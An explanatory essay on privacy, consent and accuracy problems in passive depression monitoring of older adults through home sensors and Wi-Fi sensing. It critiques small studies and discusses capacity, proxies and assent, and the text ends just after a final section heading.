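# Privacy, consent and surveillance in passive depression monitoring through home sensors, internet logs and social-media video

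## What is passive depression monitoring, and who is being watched?

Passive depression monitoring is the attempt to tell whether someone is depressed from data they produce in everyday life, without asking them anything. The data can come from motion detectors in a flat, records of when a household's devices go online, or videos people post about their week. Software bases its estimate on patterns in the data that tend to go with depression, such as broken sleep or fewer outings. Researchers often call the wider field digital phenotyping.

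Monitoring is passive when it collects data without the person having to do anything. Dumas, Hokayem and colleagues (2026), in *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions*, distinguish passive input, which a phone's sensors record by themselves, from active input, such as a short mood survey that the phone's owner fills in. A person can end active collection by not answering, but passive collection continues until someone, usually the operator, switches it off. The operator is whoever runs the system and decides what it collects and who sees the results.

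Two invented people will serve as examples of those whom such systems observe. Ada is 78 and lives with her husband in a flat where her son has had motion sensors installed. These are ambient sensors, which are fixed in the home rather than worn. Ben is 24 and posts a weekly vlog, or video diary, on a public channel. Nobody has asked him about his mood. Ada's flat has little equipment by research standards. For *Older Adults' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Passive Sensors to Measure Loneliness*, a team asked 17 people aged 65 or over to accept seven types of sensor in their homes for six months, including mattress sensors, electricity meters and detectors in the kitchen and bathroom.

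### What the software learns to predict

*Psychiatry in the age of AI* notes that psychiatrists have no visible biomarker for depression, so they diagnose it from symptoms and from what patients tell them. In research, the reference standard is a semi-structured interview in which a trained clinician asks about symptoms, judges the answers and rules out other explanations, according to Köse, Petzold and colleagues (2025) in *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*. Because this takes an expert's time for every participant, most researchers instead use a depression scale, a questionnaire with a score.

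The scale they use most is the PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire). Its nine questions match the nine criteria for a major depressive episode in the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis. People rate how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", for a total of 0 to 27. By convention, 10 or more counts as probable depression. The Geriatric Depression Scale (GDS) is designed for older people. Its 15-item version dates from 1986 and needs only yes or no answers, which makes it easier for people with some cognitive impairment. A third scale, the CES-D (Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale), is used mostly in population research.

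A high score is a reason to look further. Köse and colleagues stress that it does not distinguish depression from other conditions with the same symptoms. A 78-year-old with heart failure who sleeps badly, tires easily and has lost her appetite will score points for each of these symptoms. *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9* compares the questionnaire with a structured diagnostic interview in 4,483 German adults. The PHQ-9, scored by its diagnostic rules and not by the cutoff of 10, identified 2.7% of them as currently depressed, and the interview identified 3.9%. Only 1.5% of the sample appeared in both groups, so the questionnaire missed about six in ten of the people whom the interview identified.

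The choice of scale matters too. Pooled estimates in *Depression among Asian-American Adults in the Community* range from 8.9% on one questionnaire to 35.6% on the CES-D. The studies also differed in their participants and cutoffs, so the scale doesn't explain the whole gap, but the gap is still a reason to choose the scale carefully when training software.

Yet developers have to train such a model on examples that already carry an answer, known as a label, and questionnaires are an easy source of labels. Of the 65 studies that Dumas and colleagues reviewed, covering physical as well as mental illness, 41 used clinical scales as labels and only 9 used diagnoses that a clinician had confirmed. Ren, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Online Behavioral Digital Phenotyping for Depression*, reviewed 74 studies of calls, texts, typing and screen use. The PHQ-9 was the most common self-report measure,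 used in 31 of them, and 24 studies included people with a clinical diagnosis of some psychiatric disorder. Home-sensor researchers also use questionnaires as labels. In *Development and Feasibility Study of HOPE Model for Prediction of Depression*, Nejadshamsi, Karami and colleagues labelled their participants by GDS score.

So when a system reports that Ada is depressed, that is usually a guess at how she would have filled in a form. This inferred depression is different from both the sensor readings behind it and a doctor's diagnosis. Ren and colleagues write that digital behaviour does not directly measure depression, and across their 74 studies no single feature of phone use pointed consistently in one direction.

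### How to read the accuracy figures

Three measures come up in almost every paper. Sensitivity is the share of depressed people whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without depression whom it leaves unflagged. Take 100 people, 20 of them depressed, and a system that flags 17 of the 20 along with 12 of the other 80. Its sensitivity is 17 out of 20, or 85%, and its specificity is 68 out of 80, also 85%. (The share of flagged people who are in fact depressed, here 17 of 29, is the positive predictive value, and it falls when depression is rarer.)

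Those percentages come from a large meta-analysis that compared the PHQ-9, at a cutoff of 10, with semi-structured interviews. They change with the cutoff. By the estimates that Köse and colleagues drew from the same meta-analysis, a cutoff of 5 catches about 94% of depressed people but clears only 54% of the rest, while a cutoff of 15 catches 52% and clears 94%. Software that produces a score also needs a cutoff. The operator, who is rarely the person being monitored, picks it and so decides how many false alarms to accept for each missed case avoided.

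The third measure, AUC (area under the curve), avoids that choice. It is the probability that a randomly chosen depressed person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without depression, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In the example above there are 20 times 80, or 1,600, such pairs, and a system that ranked 1,392 of them correctly would have an AUC of 0.87. A test with a good AUC can still give many false alarms once someone sets a cutoff. In *Reliability and validity of Azeri Turkish version of geriatric depression scale*, the GDS had an AUC of about 0.87, but it put depression at 18.3%, compared with 11.4% in clinical interviews.

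Accuracy in these papers normally means agreement with the label, which is itself sometimes wrong. Software that copied the PHQ-9 perfectly would miss the same 15 in every 100 depressed people that the PHQ-9 misses. If the software agreed with the questionnaire only 85% of the time, whether the questionnaire came out positive or negative, and its mistakes were unrelated to the questionnaire's own, it would miss more. Of 100 depressed people, it would flag 85% of the 85 whom the questionnaire identifies and 15% of the 15 whom it misses, or about 74 or 75 in total. Real errors probably overlap, which would change the total. A reported "85% sensitivity" may therefore refer to the share of people with a positive questionnaire result whom the software flags, rather than the share of people with depression.

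### The case for monitoring

Depression is common in old age, but estimates vary by source. WHO's *World mental health today* (2025) estimates that 6.0% of people aged 75 to 79, Ada's age group, had a depressive disorder in 2021, compared with 4.7% of those aged 20 to 24. Among people over 70, the figure was 6.7% for women and 4.9% for men. US questionnaire data show a different age pattern. Brody and Hughes's *Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults* (2025) reports that 8.7% of Americans aged 60 or over scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 between August 2021 and August 2023, the lowest rate of any age group. The rate was 14.3% among men aged 20 to 39, the group that includes Ben.

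The WHO numbers are modelled estimates of disorders across the world. The American numbers count people in one country who score above a cutoff, a method that Köse and colleagues say can overstate true prevalence by a factor of two or three. The American survey also leaves out people in institutions such as nursing homes. These differences don't fully explain why depression rises from youth to old age in one source and falls in the other. Both sources indicate that several in every hundred older people are depressed at any given time.

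Mental illness in older people is often underrecognised and undertreated, and stigma discourages people from seeking help, according to WHO's *Mental health of older adults* (2026). Older adults are also less likely to put distress into words, according to Vogka and Stavrakis's *Smart Wearable Technologies for Autonomous Mental Health Monitoring in the Elderly* (2026). *Association between sleep and physical activity data, and depressive symptoms*, a study from Thailand, notes that patients and clinicians tend to attribute depressive symptoms such as loss of appetite, insomnia, slowed movement and forgetfulness to old age.

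Questionnaires help only if they reach people and people can answer them accurately. In Thailand in 2022, only 68% of older people were screened, even with a very short form, and the Thai researchers add that poor memory can distort the answers. Questionnaires also capture only occasional points in time. Kim, Bein and colleagues (2026), in *Smartphone-Based Passive Sensing of Activity Levels and Behavioral Activation During Psychosocial Interventions*, followed 75 depressed people with an average age of about 71 through nine weeks of treatment or a comparison programme. Participants were due to complete an activity questionnaire three times during the study, while their phones logged steps and time away from home every day.

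On roughly half the days, the researchers' software judged that the participant had not been using or carrying the phone, and the team had to fill in estimated values. These gaps are the best argument for putting the sensor on the wall. Ada doesn't have to wear, charge or remember anything, and the sensor still records data on days when she feels too low to pick up her phone.

How well this works in practice is much less certain. Vogka and Stavrakis started with 218 records on wearable and ambient systems for older people's mental health and found 11 studies that met their criteria. Most of the systems had not been properly tested with older users. Kim and colleagues explicitly present passive sensing as a complement to clinical assessment, not a replacement for it.

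The case for passive monitoring is weaker for Ben, because he could answer nine questions on his phone in a few minutes if anyone sent them to him. But young men tend not to volunteer this kind of information, and in Brody and Hughes' survey, only a third of American males aged 12 and over who scored as depressed reported receiving counselling or therapy in the previous year. A system that detected signs of depression in his videos might reach him before anyone else did.

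Passive monitoring is useful because it needs no cooperation, but that is also why it makes people uneasy. It can reach a depressed person who would never fill in a form, as well as someone who saw the form, understood it and would have said no.

### Four places where harm can enter

Monitoring covers four steps: collecting data, inferring depression from it, disclosing the result, and acting on it. An operator can hurt someone by mishandling any one of these steps, even if they handle the others well.

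Even if the sensors in Ada's flat fed no depression software, they would still log when someone gets up in the night, how long the bathroom is in use and when the front door opens. A simple motion detector does not distinguish Ada from her husband, so the log would include his nights too. If either of them minds, collection alone would take away some of that person's privacy at home.

Even if Ada agrees to the sensors and only a careful doctor sees the result, the inference can still be wrong, because the same behaviour means different things in different lives. An early pilot, *Use of Passive Sensing in Psychotherapy Studies in Late Life* (2021), tracked three people in treatment for depression after elder abuse. The researchers had expected that more time at home might reflect isolation, but one participant, a man of 62, reported his highest level of activity when he was spending more time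 at home and more time in conversation. The phone logged minutes of talk and discarded the content, so the team could not tell whether a participant had been speaking to a friend or to the abuser. If Ada stays in for a fortnight to nurse her husband through flu, software may well classify this as withdrawal. The opposite mistake, a reassuring score when she is depressed, is harder to notice and could lead her son to stop asking how she is.

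Disclosure can do harm even when the estimate is right. These systems are often designed specifically to inform relatives. *Clinical Outcomes of Passive Sensors in Remote Monitoring* describes a dementia study in which caregivers received alerts about unusual activity, which kept them aware of how the person was doing. Many families would welcome that. But according to WHO, one in six older adults suffers abuse, often from their own carers, and an alert that one of them is low and withdrawn may go to the abuser. Even if Ada's son is entirely kind, he would find out before she did, and she would lose the chance to decide whether to tell him.

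Even when a result is correct and reaches the right people, its value depends on what they do with it. *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used response and usage logs from a companion robot called Hyodol, collected from 215 older people in South Korea, to predict who was at risk and needed specialised care at a local health centre. Such a referral helps only if good care follows. WHO estimates that only about 9% of people with major depression worldwide get minimally adequate treatment, so Ada could give up her privacy, receive an accurate warning and then wait months for an appointment. Or her son could take the warning as proof that she can't cope and start pressing her to leave the flat. A platform might respond to an accurate estimate about Ben by showing him a helpline number, or by sending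 the police to his home to check on him.

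## How do home sensors produce an estimate of depression?

The motion detectors in a flat like Ada's are usually passive infrared sensors, which register a warm body moving across their field of view but don't measure mood. Software works in several stages to get from "something moved in the hall at 2.14 am" to "this resident is probably depressed", and each stage depends on rules that somebody chose.

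### From a movement to a score

*A Personalised Formal Verification Framework for Monitoring Activities of Daily Living* (2025) describes homes where movement within seven metres switches an infrared sensor from "clear" to "detected" for 30 seconds, and further movement restarts the timer. Because the sensor has only these two states, ten minutes of anxious pacing in the kitchen could produce the same record as chopping onions for the same length of time.

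Each time a sensor changes state, the system logs the time and the sensor's name. Wuestney, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Using Indoor Movement Complexity in Smart Homes to Detect Frailty*, studied 11 people whose homes each had 11 to 22 sensors, some aimed at the bed, the toilet or a favourite chair. The busiest fortnight in each home produced between about 19,000 and 63,000 messages, not counting the "off" signals, which the team discarded.

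The software then infers behaviour from the log. Suppose Ada's bedroom sensor fires at 11.10 pm and no sensor fires again until the one in the hall at 2.14 am. The bathroom sensor fires next, then the bedroom sensor at 2.22, and then none until 6.40. A simple program would record about seven hours and twenty minutes of sleep with one eight-minute interruption. If Ada lay still but awake from midnight until two, the program would count that time as sleep.

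A pressure mat under the mattress gives a better record of when someone is in bed, but researchers still need rules to interpret it. Soreq, Kolanko and colleagues (2025), in *Contactless longitudinal monitoring in the home characterizes aging*, marked every minute as in or out of bed and joined periods in bed that were less than 30 minutes apart. They classed a period as daytime if it started between 8 am and 8 pm and ended on the same date, so a period in bed from 7.30 pm to 11.30 pm would count as daytime.

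The system then computes features, the summary numbers that a model uses. A single row of them can cover months of a person's life. They might include average hours of sleep, the percentage of nights with an interruption, or kitchen activations per hour, each calculated over a week, a fortnight or longer.

The last stage is a classifier, a program that sorts rows into "depressed" and "not depressed". During training, it uses the depression-scale labels to search for a rule that separates the two groups. One of the simplest kinds, a decision tree, is a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether average sleep is below six hours and, if so, whether interruptions occur on more than 60% of nights. The rule is based on whatever differences happened to separate the people in the training data.

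Researchers test the rule on rows held back from training, called a test set. In cross-validation, they repeat the training and testing, holding back a different part of the data each time. If the product is meant for new homes, the test rows have to come from people whose data was not used in training.

### The HOPE study

The HOPE (Home-Based Older Adults' Depression Prediction) study detects movement through changes in the Wi-Fi signal itself, rather than through motion sensors that send their readings over Wi-Fi. Nejadshamsi and colleagues installed a device at each home's network access point. Wi-Fi signals are stable in an empty room and fluctuate when people move through it. The device measures changes in the signal's strength and in its channel state information, a more detailed description of how the signal travels. Software converts these measurements into bedtimes, waking times,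 sleep interruptions and daily activity. The paper says home Wi-Fi "does not pose privacy risks", even though this equipment logs when people get up at night.

The team recruited six people aged 65 or over in 2022. Two withdrew because of internet problems, and the system monitored the other four at 15-minute intervals for six months. At the end, each completed the 15-item GDS and the Edmonton Frailty Scale once. One woman scored 10 on the GDS, and the team labelled her as depressed. The paper puts the other three between 0 and 4, but it also gives a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, which fit only scores of 3, 4 and 5. Because the team labelled six months of data using a single questionnaire at the end, there is no way to know whether the woman was depressed in the first month.

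The model has three stages. The first selects useful features, the second compresses them into a smaller set of combined measures, and the third uses those measures to make the classification. The researchers tried five methods for the first stage, four for the second and twelve for the third, or 240 combinations. The best combination used a decision tree for the third stage and had an accuracy of 87.5%, a sensitivity of 90% and a positive predictive value of 88.3%. It used average sleep duration, the number of sleep interruptions, their average length, the percentage of nights with interruptions, and the frailty score. Two methods of estimating each feature's influence both ranked the percentage of nights with interruptions first.

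These results are very weak evidence. Labelling everyone "not depressed" would have been right for three of the four participants, an accuracy of 75%. Some of the 240 models could also have succeeded by chance. If each prediction had been a coin toss, about 15 models would have got all four people right. The team ran each model ten times, but always on the same four people, so the repeat runs did not enlarge the sample.

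The validation has a more basic problem. According to the paper, each round trained the model on three participants and tested it on the fourth. When the fourth was the depressed woman, the training data contained no depressed people. An ordinary decision tree can only output labels that appear in its training data, so it should have classified her as "not depressed" every time. Sensitivity should have been zero, and the paper doesn't explain the reported 90%.

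The paper reports an average sensitivity of 90% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If each test included only one depressed person, counted once, every run would score either 0 or 100%. An average of 90% would then require nine successes and one failure, which gives a standard deviation of about 30 points. The reported 20 would fit eight runs at 100% and two at 50%, but a score of 50% requires at least two depressed samples. The team may have split each participant's six months of data into several samples and included some of the depressed woman's data in the training set. The model could then have learned to recognise her household rather than depression.

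This kind of leakage can greatly inflate measured accuracy. Bautista-Salinas, Roca González and colleagues (2019), in *Monitoring and Prediction of Mood in Elderly People during Daily Life Activities*, gave wristbands to four people aged 55 to 67 and asked about their mood several times a day. They used each answer to label the readings around it, which the software divided into one-minute pieces. When they split the pieces at random, neighbouring minutes with the same label could end up in both the training and test sets, and the best accuracy for an individual's mood was about 90%. When they held back a whole day for testing, accuracy fell below 40%.

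Nejadshamsi and colleagues call their work a feasibility study and ask readers to interpret it with caution. The study shows that a router-based device can collect sleep and activity data for six months in some older people's homes. It is still unclear whether those data reveal depression. Aerial Technologies, which makes the sensing system, helped to fund the study and employed one of its authors, although the paper declares no conflicts of interest.

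### The Australian smart homes

Australian researchers used data from more homes, collected during a one-year trial in which participants completed the GDS at the start, after six months and at the end. *Detecting Depression-related Movement Changes in Older Adults using Smart Home Motion Sensors* (2023) compares those scores with daytime movement. Participants generally moved less when their score was in the depressed range. The difference was statistically significant when someone's result changed between depressed and not depressed for the first time.

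Comparing people with themselves is sensible because their floor plan and long-standing habits mostly stay the same. But their health can change along with their mood, and the researchers acknowledge that reduced movement may be a general indicator of health risks.

Several of the same researchers then tried machine learning. Dennis, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of In-Home Movement Patterns for Depression Assessment in Older Adults*, started with 98 participants. They removed 47 who lived with someone else, to avoid mixing up residents' movements, and 21 whose motion data were incomplete. The first criterion would have excluded Ada. The remaining 30 people had an average age of 85.

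For each completed Geriatric Depression Scale (GDS) questionnaire, the researchers averaged the hourly sensor activations in each room over a 14-day period around the questionnaire. This gave 9 depressed results and 32 not-depressed results. One person could contribute up to three results, so the 9 depressed results may have come from as few as three people. The researchers then discarded some of the not-depressed results to make the two groups closer in size.

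The study's best model, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees. It correctly identified 4 of the 9 depressed results and wrongly flagged 5 of the 17 others as depressed. Its AUC was 0.67. Its accuracy was 61.5%, lower than the 65% that calling every result "not depressed" would have achieved.

Even this modest performance may be overstated. The team used five-fold cross-validation, but the paper does not state that all of a person's results were kept in the same fold. The features included age, marital status, type of housing and level of home care, which together could easily identify an individual, such as an 88-year-old widow in a rented flat, whose earlier result might have been in the training data.

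Home-care level was also among the most influential features, alongside kitchen and bathroom activity. It records how much help someone needs, so it is nearly a measure of frailty, and the model may be detecting that rather than depression. HOPE has the same problem because its model used a frailty score as an input. The woman with depression scored 7. The other three participants must have scored 7, 2 and 1, the only scores that fit their published mean and standard deviation, so one of them was as frail as she was. Frailty alone therefore can't explain the labels, but four people are far too few to separate its effect from that of depression.

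### Larger and newer studies

The largest of these studies of in-home movement and mood is more than a decade old, and its results don't fully agree with the Australian ones. In *Associations Between Observed In‐Home Behaviors and Self‐Reported Low Mood*, Thielke, Mattek and colleagues (2014) followed 157 people in and around Portland, Oregon, for an average of 3.7 years. Participants averaged 84 years old and answered a health questionnaire every week. Of 18,960 mood reports, roughly 490 (2.6%) involved low mood.

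In weeks when people reported low mood, they spent less time away from home and less time on the computer, but their walking speed and their movement between rooms did not change. On average, people who often reported low mood behaved no differently from those who rarely did. A low week is milder than a positive result on a depression scale, so the Australian finding could still be right. But since a study of this size found no change in movement between rooms, a classifier that relies on such movement needs strong evidence of its own.

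Newer studies have not settled the matter. Of the ten studies that *Clinical Outcomes of Passive Sensors in Remote Monitoring* groups under dementia, cognitive impairment, ageing and depression, only one concerned depression. *Machine learning applications across living environments, activity behaviors, and mental health* (2026) includes a study of 47 older people living alone in Incheon, South Korea, who wore activity trackers. The researchers trained their models on 30 participants and tested them on the other 17, but did not test them on anyone outside the study.

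The companion-robot study by Jung and colleagues has a much better test. They trained their model on 170 people who took part in 2024 and tested it on 45 new people in 2025. Participants who screened positive went on to video interviews, and a psychiatrist made the final diagnoses. The model identified 9 of the 10 people with depression but also flagged 28 of the 35 others, which is only slightly better than flagging people at random. It also had more information than a motion sensor provides. The robot asked about mood, pain, sleep, meals and medication every day, so the monitoring was only partly passive.

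It is also unclear how well any of these participants represent older people living alone. South Korea had 2.138 million one-person households headed by someone aged 65 or over in 2023, according to *Explainable AI for Digital Health*. An earlier study using infrared sensors, *Unobtrusive monitoring to detect depression for elderly with chronic illnesses*, covers three months of data from 20 people living alone.

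Recruitment narrows the range further. Nejadshamsi and colleagues excluded people with balance disorders, walking aids or active mental health problems that would impede participation. *Using Digital Phenotyping for Depression Screening in Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, another Korean study, accepted only people without cognitive impairment or physical disability who could concentrate through a 90-minute interview. Of the 683 people interviewed, 411 agreed to long-term monitoring through a phone app. Jung and colleagues enrolled 443 people, but fewer than half completed the process and entered the analysis. Depression reduces energy and concentration, so these eligibility rules, refusals and dropouts probably remove some of the people a monitor is supposed to find.

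### Illness produces the same signals

Researchers use the same sensors, and often the same features, to look for other conditions. *Floor Plan-Agnostic Detection of Gait Speed Drifts Using Ambient Sensors* (2026) presents a way to detect slower walking, a sign of physical decline, from motion and door sensors. *Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care* (Kadem, Masri and colleagues, 2025) describes networks of ambient sensors that can reveal changes in routine linked to cognitive or functional decline.

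Broken sleep is an example of the overlap. Soreq and colleagues compared 83 people with Alzheimer's disease with 13,588 people from the general population and found that the patients spent longer in bed and got up more often. The patients' sleep index also changed during acute illness. Studies in *Clinical Outcomes of Passive Sensors in Remote Monitoring* found that people with mild cognitive impairment also had more sleep interruptions, and used the bathroom and kitchen more, the two rooms that mattered most in the Australian depression model.

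A classifier trained only to separate "depressed" from "not depressed" cannot identify heart failure, and may mistake its effects for depression. One of the people Wuestney and colleagues followed, a woman in her seventies with heart failure, moved about less at home and went out less during spells of exhaustion and breathlessness. Thielke and colleagues found that people also went out less in weeks of low mood.

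Events outside the home can also change how people move inside it. Wuestney and colleagues saw sudden shifts in two participants' movement patterns during a month of wildfire smoke. *Behavioral Markers in Older Adults During COVID-19 Confinement* describes how lockdown altered movement at home, with large differences between individuals. Wuestney's team could interpret such changes because a nurse phoned each participant every week. The sensor data alone would have left several plausible explanations.

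If Ada's routine changes sharply, somebody should check on her, whether the cause is depression or a urinary infection. That makes it reasonable to send an alert that her routine has changed, but it doesn't justify an alert that she is depressed.

### Ada's hip

Suppose Ada injures her hip and sleeps badly for three weeks. Suppose also that the system can separate her movements from her husband's, which makes an accurate estimate more likely. The figures below are invented, but the features are the kind these studies use.

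| Feature | Three weeks before | Three weeks after | Actual reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sleep per night | 7 hours | 5.5 hours | Pain keeps her awake |
| Nights with an interruption | 8 of 21 | 20 of 21 | She gets up to ease the hip |
| Average length of interruption | 6 minutes | 25 minutes | She waits in a chair for a painkiller to work |
| Kitchen activations per hour | 8 | 3 | Her husband does the cooking |
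| Time out of the flat per day | 2 hours | 15 minutes | The stairs hurt |

The two-question decision tree from earlier classifies Ada as depressed because her average sleep is below six hours and she has interruptions on 95% of nights, above the 60% limit. Before the injury, it would have stopped at the first question and classified her as not depressed.

Ada could instead have a healthy hip and be depressed. She might wake at three and sit in the chair, lose interest in cooking and stop going out. If her row contains the same five numbers, the classifier must give the same result, however sophisticated it is. Training on thousands more homes could give a better estimate of how many people with such a row are depressed, perhaps 30 in 100, but it could not show whether Ada is one of the 30.

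More features would help a little in telling an injury from depression. A sudden drop in walking speed on one afternoon, for example, would suggest an injury. A frailty score might not help much, because a bad hip could raise that too. An injury also doesn't rule out depression, because three weeks of pain and confinement could bring it on. The alert would then be right, even though pain had caused most of the changes that triggered it.

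Something similar happened to a man in his eighties with Parkinson's disease in the study by Wuestney and colleagues. As his health declined, he went out less and spent more time in his recliner, including at night. A system that counted only time in the bedroom as sleep could have recorded those nights as sleepless. A nurse was in touch with him every week, so the researchers knew about his worsening symptoms and the fall that had cracked his ribs. Ada's son could likewise learn about the hip by asking her why she was up at three.

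## Can an older adult validly consent to being monitored at home?

Ada's son arranged for the sensors, which is typical. Older adults often have no say in how and why others use technology in their care, according to Clara Berridge, a social work researcher interviewed in the University of Washington's *Older adults want more say in companion robots, AI and data collection* (2023).

In medical and research ethics, agreement usually counts as informed consent only if it meets five conditions. The person must be told what is involved (disclosure), understand it, have the mental ability to make this particular decision (capacity), be free from undue pressure (voluntariness) and have a real way to change their mind (withdrawal). An agreement could satisfy the separate rules on explicit consent in European data protection law and still fail to meet these conditions.

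The five conditions suit an operation, which happens once. Monitoring can run for years, during which both the software and Ada change. She can give valid consent on the day the sensors go up if somebody explains them properly, but keeping that consent valid is much harder.

### What did Ada agree to?

Suppose Ada's son told her that the sensors would let him know if she fell, and she agreed to them. A year later the company adds a depression score. It uses the same detectors and log, so no engineer visits and nothing in the flat looks different. Ada has not agreed to the score, just as a patient who gives blood for a cholesterol test has not agreed to an HIV test on the same sample. She accepted being watched in return for a fall alert, and nobody asked her about having her mood estimated.

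It would be better for the company to ask Ada again about each new kind of inference and leave it switched off until she agrees. The company can't list every possible inference at the start, because researchers keep finding new ones. Asking for consent to "wellbeing insights" doesn't help either, because the phrase is too broad for Ada to know what she is agreeing to.

She would also need to know how often the score is wrong. The studies of home-sensor depression models are too small to estimate this, so an accurate leaflet would have to state that the error rate for someone like her is unknown.

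Even full disclosure doesn't guarantee understanding. Depp, Holden and Granholm (2025), in *Digital Measurement of Subjective Experiences in Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias (AD/ADRD)*, write that the technical and privacy questions around passive sensing can be very hard even for people with no cognitive impairment. *Older Adults’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Passive Sensors to Measure Loneliness*, the study of 17 people in Philadelphia, gives a small example. None of the participants had significant cognitive impairment, and the researchers told them that the sensors would track behaviour that might go with loneliness and encouraged them to fill in a weekly loneliness questionnaire. Yet in the final interviews, one participant still asked what information the team was collecting and why.

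Asking Ada a question might reveal a misunderstanding that her signature wouldn't. For example, somebody could ask what her son will learn from the system if she has flu and stays in bed for four days. If she answers "that I haven't fallen", she has understood the fall detector but not the depression score.

### What older people say they would accept

Tian, Duong and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored and Cared for at Home*, interviewed 67 people in German-speaking Switzerland: 27 older people, 23 paid carers and 17 relatives. The interviewers showed them pictures of devices, from smartwatches to robots, and asked what they thought. People in all three groups found ambient sensors too invasive for the home, especially in bedrooms and bathrooms. One older participant compared being watched to being treated as a dangerous criminal.

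That may count less against monitoring a flat like Ada's than it seems to, because the researchers put cameras and motion detectors in one category, and most of the objections they quote are about cameras. Non-visual sensors also made people uncomfortable, though less so. The participants were judging from pictures, and Tian and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who had used smart-home technology worried less about privacy, and more about usefulness, than people who had not.

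American studies have found more willingness. *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* covers 112 adults aged 50 and over, recruited between 2018 and 2022. They were interested in sensors that take no images, and the more they felt they needed monitoring, the more comfortable they were with it. In the Philadelphia study, most participants hardly noticed the equipment after a while, though some complained about lights flashing at night. But all 17 had volunteered to have sensors installed, so people who hate the idea were probably missing. *A review of older adults’ acceptance of health monitoring tools*, from October 2026, reports that older adults and their families often refuse devices that record images, sound or pressure, which would include a pressure-sensing mattress mat.

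People who accept monitoring usually set conditions. The Swiss participants wanted data collection to have a health purpose, and they wanted a say in who saw the results. They were mostly content to share them with doctors, carers and relatives they got on with, but not with insurers, banks or private companies. Excluding private companies can be difficult because one often runs the system.

Older adults may not want to share their data even with relatives. One person in Philadelphia would have given the data to a therapist, while another would be "a little selective" about friends and family. The 2026 review also mentions older people who won't share monitoring data with relatives or healthcare providers. One of the Swiss relatives thought a quick look at a parent's data would be useful but said it was generally none of a child's business.

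I don't read any of this as acceptance of a depression score. The Philadelphia study comes closest, since it was about a feeling, but one participant called the whole thing a waste of money because a machine can't feel loneliness.

### When the ability to decide is in doubt

Mental capacity is assessed for a particular decision at a particular time. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person has capacity if they can understand the relevant information, retain it for long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate a choice. Adults are presumed to have capacity, and an unwise choice doesn't prove that they lack it. A person with mild dementia might be able to decide about a door sensor that alerts her son when she goes out at night. Deciding about a depression score is harder, because she would have to keep in mind what the software infers, how it could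 be wrong and who would be told the result.

A person diagnosed with dementia may still be able to give valid consent. *A Dashboard for Managing an Ecosystem and People With Dementia*, the protocol for a pilot in Italy, the Netherlands and Taiwan, notes that people with dementia may keep their decision-making skills for a long time and that those in the early stages may still follow a simplified consent form. Capacity can also fluctuate. In *Implications of Public Disclosure of Personal Information in a Mobile Alert App*, a worker who counsels people with dementia describes it as "not an on/off button" and says someone may be completely fine with an alert system one day and not at all fine with it the next.

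Most people with depression can decide about their own care, and they usually understand what they hear. When depression does impair a decision, it tends to affect how the person weighs the information. Someone who thinks she is beyond help may refuse monitoring for that reason, or agree to it because she no longer cares what happens to her. Ada's son could therefore mistake a sensible refusal for a symptom. The depression score can't resolve their disagreement because it is far too unreliable, and using it to override her refusal would mean running the software she had refused.

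In dementia, as Depp and colleagues point out, the impairments that make it hard to answer a questionnaire also make it hard to give consent. The people with the best case for passive monitoring are therefore often the least able to agree to it. Kadem and colleagues rate ambient sensors as best suited to advanced dementia, partly because they don't require the person's compliance. But this also removes a way to refuse that people have with a wristband, which they can take off. *Enhancing Enrollment and Adherence in Long-Term Wearable Research on Dementia* quotes a warning that people who forget why they are being monitored may become agitated and disable or destroy the equipment. Engineers may treat this as a fault, but the person could equally be refusing to be monitored.

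### Who decides, and when?

One answer is to ask for consent repeatedly. Researchers in the three-country pilot planned to check consent throughout the study and to put the wishes of the person with dementia ahead of the family's. Repeated consent also suits software that changes. But if Ada says yes on Monday and no on Tuesday, somebody has to decide which answer counts. Switching the system off after every "no" is safest for her privacy, but it might leave the system off on the days when she feels worst. Asking again can also upset someone who had forgotten about the sensors.

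Ada could instead decide now whether to be monitored once she can no longer consent, but few people do this. Participants in *A balancing act*, a study of alert systems for missing people with dementia, said that families typically don't discuss consent before someone disappears. Even if Ada writes a careful advance statement at 78, she can't know what the software will infer about her in her mid-eighties or how she will feel about it. If she later becomes frightened of the detectors, her earlier consent is a poor reason to leave them up.

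Assent is agreement, in words or behaviour, from someone who can't give full consent, and seeking it gives weight to what that person wants at the time. The protocol *Delirium superimposed on dementia in nursing homes* requires written consent from a resident's legal representative, but researchers must stop an assessment if the resident shows signs of not wanting it. The representative can refuse the activity sensor separately, and staff must remove it if it causes distress. This works for an adhesive patch, which a resident can feel and pick at. But a ceiling detector gives her nothing to react to, so staff can learn very little from her silence about whether she minds.

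That leaves a proxy, someone who decides on her behalf. Swiss law gives relatives the right to decide for a patient who lacks capacity, according to *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* (Lahr, Schulze and colleagues, 2025). In England and Wales, being next of kin doesn't by itself confer that power. Researchers there can approach a "personal consultee", whose job is to advise on what the person would want, according to *An intervention to provide nutritional care for people living with dementia*.

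Ada's son would be the obvious proxy, but he has a conflict of interest because the system eases his worry and he receives the results. Lahr and colleagues acknowledge that relatives may also be curious about things that should stay private. They add that relatives who agree to monitoring may not know what data the system collects, so a proxy's consent can be as uninformed as anyone else's.

These methods work better together than separately. Ada's advance statement could set the most monitoring allowed, her reactions at the time could reduce it, and a proxy could decide within those limits. Ideally the proxy would be someone who doesn't receive the alerts. Many older people have only one relative who could do either job, so a doctor or an independent advocate should at least check that relative's decision.

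### When the alternative is a care home

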